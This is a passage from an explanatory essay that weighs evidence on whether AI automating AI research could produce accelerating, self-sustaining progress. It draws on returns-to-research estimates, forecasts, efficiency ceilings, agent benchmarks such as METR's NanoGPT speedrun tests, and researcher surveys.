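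These adjustments almost triple the estimate and then cut it by more than two thirds. The final figure is close to the first only because the adjustments roughly cancel, and a slightly different guess at any step would move it across 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and get almost exactly 1, and Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency alone is 1.07. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share data and all cover a period when staff and chips were growing quickly. The estimates make values of r between about 0.5 and 3 plausible but don't establish whether r is above or below 1.

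### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate to forecast what would happen if AI took over all the research at one company while its stock of chips stayed fixed. In their scenario, 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each researcher. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Three years of progress at recent rates equals a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training.

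The 60% figure depends less on r than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They also assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so one year at the new pace would contain four years of total progress, even without further acceleration. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so acceleration adds little to the central forecast, though it matters much more for reaching ten years of progress in one year.

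The eightfold jump is therefore the assumption to examine, and there is little evidence for it. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of how much such automation would speed up overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speedup for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

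### How close the ceiling is

Some improvements have a limit that research cannot raise. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Halving the unused capacity makes the kernel 1.5 times as fast, halving it again makes the kernel another 1.17 times as fast, and a third halving adds only 7%. Other easy gains in AI were available only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

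Nobody knows how efficient AI software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI research is fully automated. They start by comparing AI with people, putting a human's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 calculations and guessing that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they think AI would have to become 100 to a million times more efficient to learn as well as people do.

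Davidson and Houlden then argue that human learning is also far from the limit of efficiency. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Developers usually train language models on about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. By that standard, the brain has far too little data for its size, because people don't live long enough to collect more. Better data, better learning algorithms and direct communication between minds might improve efficiency by another four to ten orders of magnitude. The brain is good evidence that training can become more efficient. The gains beyond the brain are mostly guesswork, as they acknowledge, and far larger than any efficiency gain that researchers have measured.

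Even a distant ceiling on software improvement can slow progress early. In one model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, so most of the improvement happens while progress is slowing.

### The argument from computational complexity

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that an intelligence explosion cannot happen because many problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. If designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

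Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that the AI could copy itself, which would already give it an equally intelligent successor. The essay then disputes each step of the wider argument, which is that AI has to solve mathematically hard problems, that even the best solver can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards.

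Complexity theory mostly describes exact solutions to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is famously hard, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the best possible. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two solvers whose running times grow at the same rate can differ in speed by a factor of a thousand. Small advantages can also add up to large ones. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, while the best program of 2016 was rated 3358. This gap gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game, and it would almost never lose a five-game match.

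This reply refutes the claim that complexity theory sets a low limit on AI, but it doesn't show that improvements to AI are easy to find. Under Naam's square law, doubling the work multiplies intelligence by only about 1.4, which is equivalent to r = 0.5. Intelligence would then rise by the same amount each year without accelerating. Naam's conclusion could be right if r is that low, but he would need evidence from AI research, and most of the estimates above are higher.

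### New algorithms for old problems

A basic algorithm may still have room for improvement after decades without progress. According to Eth and Davidson, nearly half of all families of algorithms have seen almost no improvement in efficiency on large problems. But in November 2026, AI found improvements to two of the most studied algorithms in computer science.

The first concerns linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources when every cost and limit is a simple sum. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Mathematicians had sought such a method for decades. The second concerns minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network. *I've been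 drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that needs no random choices and runs in time proportional to the network's size. They credit an OpenAI model with the main ideas.

These results show that people had not exhausted the basic algorithms, but a better guarantee for the worst case doesn't by itself make a company's software faster. The simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programming, can take extremely long in contrived cases but usually solves real problems quickly. For spanning trees, the best earlier guarantee exceeded time proportional to the number of links only by a factor that is at most four for any network that could exist. The new method also reaches a limit, because any method has to read every link at least once.

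Neither result makes training a language model noticeably cheaper. They matter for self-improvement because estimates of r are based on how hard it was for people to find each improvement. If AI can find ideas that people missed for decades, many improvements may be within its reach when it takes over the research, though it is unclear how long they would last.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches of an apple tree. Apples are possible improvements. A person can reach all of them but picks more slowly. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with λ and r, the share of apples left on the tree is:

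apples left = h e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) e^(−px)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and p and q are their respective rates of finding apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the robot can never reach more than 40% of the apples but finds those five times as fast per dollar as people do, with spending in millions of dollars and p equal to 1. The first $196,000 spent on the robot picks a quarter of all the apples, while people would need $288,000 to pick as many. After that, an extra dollar gets more apples if it is spent on people. A manager who looks only at totals might notice this much too late, because the robot's total stays ahead of what people would have picked for the same money until spending reaches about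 $440,000.

The model implies that each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress, after which people continue at the same percentage rate as before. Running the same agent twice doesn't give twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could improve leading algorithms by as much as a professional would in a week to a month before getting stuck. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to a small language model's training. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, but most were adjustments to settings. By contrast, Muon, a new training method invented by people, reduced training time in the NanoGPT speedrun by 21% on its own.

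In this model, the loop sustains itself if each generation raises the robot's reach by more than the last one did, which depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach. The new linear-programming algorithm suggests that the reach rose a great deal during 2026, at least in mathematics. The model leaves out people working with agents, and human discoveries that create new easy improvements for agents to find. Both would make real progress smoother than the model's series of jumps.

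### When an agent stops paying

METR tested this pattern on the NanoGPT speedrun in July 2026. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave agents more than $10,000 each to improve a version that trained in about 86 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,000, enough to pay for little more than a 1% improvement by people.

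Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more careful setup would have been much cheaper, but doubts that it would have raised the largest improvement the agents could find. METR also couldn't tell whether developers had already trained their models on this problem, which would affect the results. Progress up to that point had been fast, and newer models have since replaced all four in the study, but it is still useful as a baseline. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents without hints recovered at most 20% of the speedup in records that people had already set.

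METR also found that the average percentage gain from each contribution to this program had stayed steady since January 2025, and that the human effort behind each one apparently had too. If that is right, improvements had not become harder to find, even though volunteers had by then cut the program's training time from 45 minutes to about a minute and a half. METR found this surprising. The evidence on effort is weak, since it comes from two interviews and a language model's guesses. Contributors may also have had growing help from AI and from ideas developed elsewhere.

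### Fifteen per cent per point

If improvements do get harder to find, each new model has to raise research productivity enough to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold of 15% per ECI point from the condition that the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research effort, the rise in capability from more efficient software, and the rise in research effort from greater capability.

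They set the first quantity at 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the second from the historical relationship between training compute and the ECI, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. On that basis, doubling efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

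Hardly any data exist for the third quantity, so the estimate relies on reports from Anthropic's staff. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but staff later reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%.

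The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. The table uses the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
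| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues note that 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate their own gains and labour is only one of the inputs to research. If staff were twice as productive, the figure would be about 4%. The loop therefore probably did not sustain itself over this period, but the margin is much less certain than it appears from the two headline numbers.

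The figure may also be rising. An average over 16 points doesn't show changes along the way, and the early models in this period may have contributed very little. If the first eight points added nothing, the last eight must have added 19% each to produce a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of no use to them. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of coding agents fits the same pattern. This growth also means research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research effort unless efficiency growth has sped up as well.

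### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree more about the outcome than about the obstacles. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven researchers named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

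In Field and colleagues' sample, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies have seen internal progress that outsiders haven't. They are also more likely to have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers profit from that belief. The sample can't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found some of the participants through personal contacts.

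In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave it an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

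Some of the milestones that researchers named in the interviews are now close. One researcher at a leading company was watching for an AI that could complete tasks that take people 40 hours, and thought this might need another five doublings of the time horizon. Other participants said the horizon was then one to two hours. By June 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so three or four of those doublings had taken less than a year.
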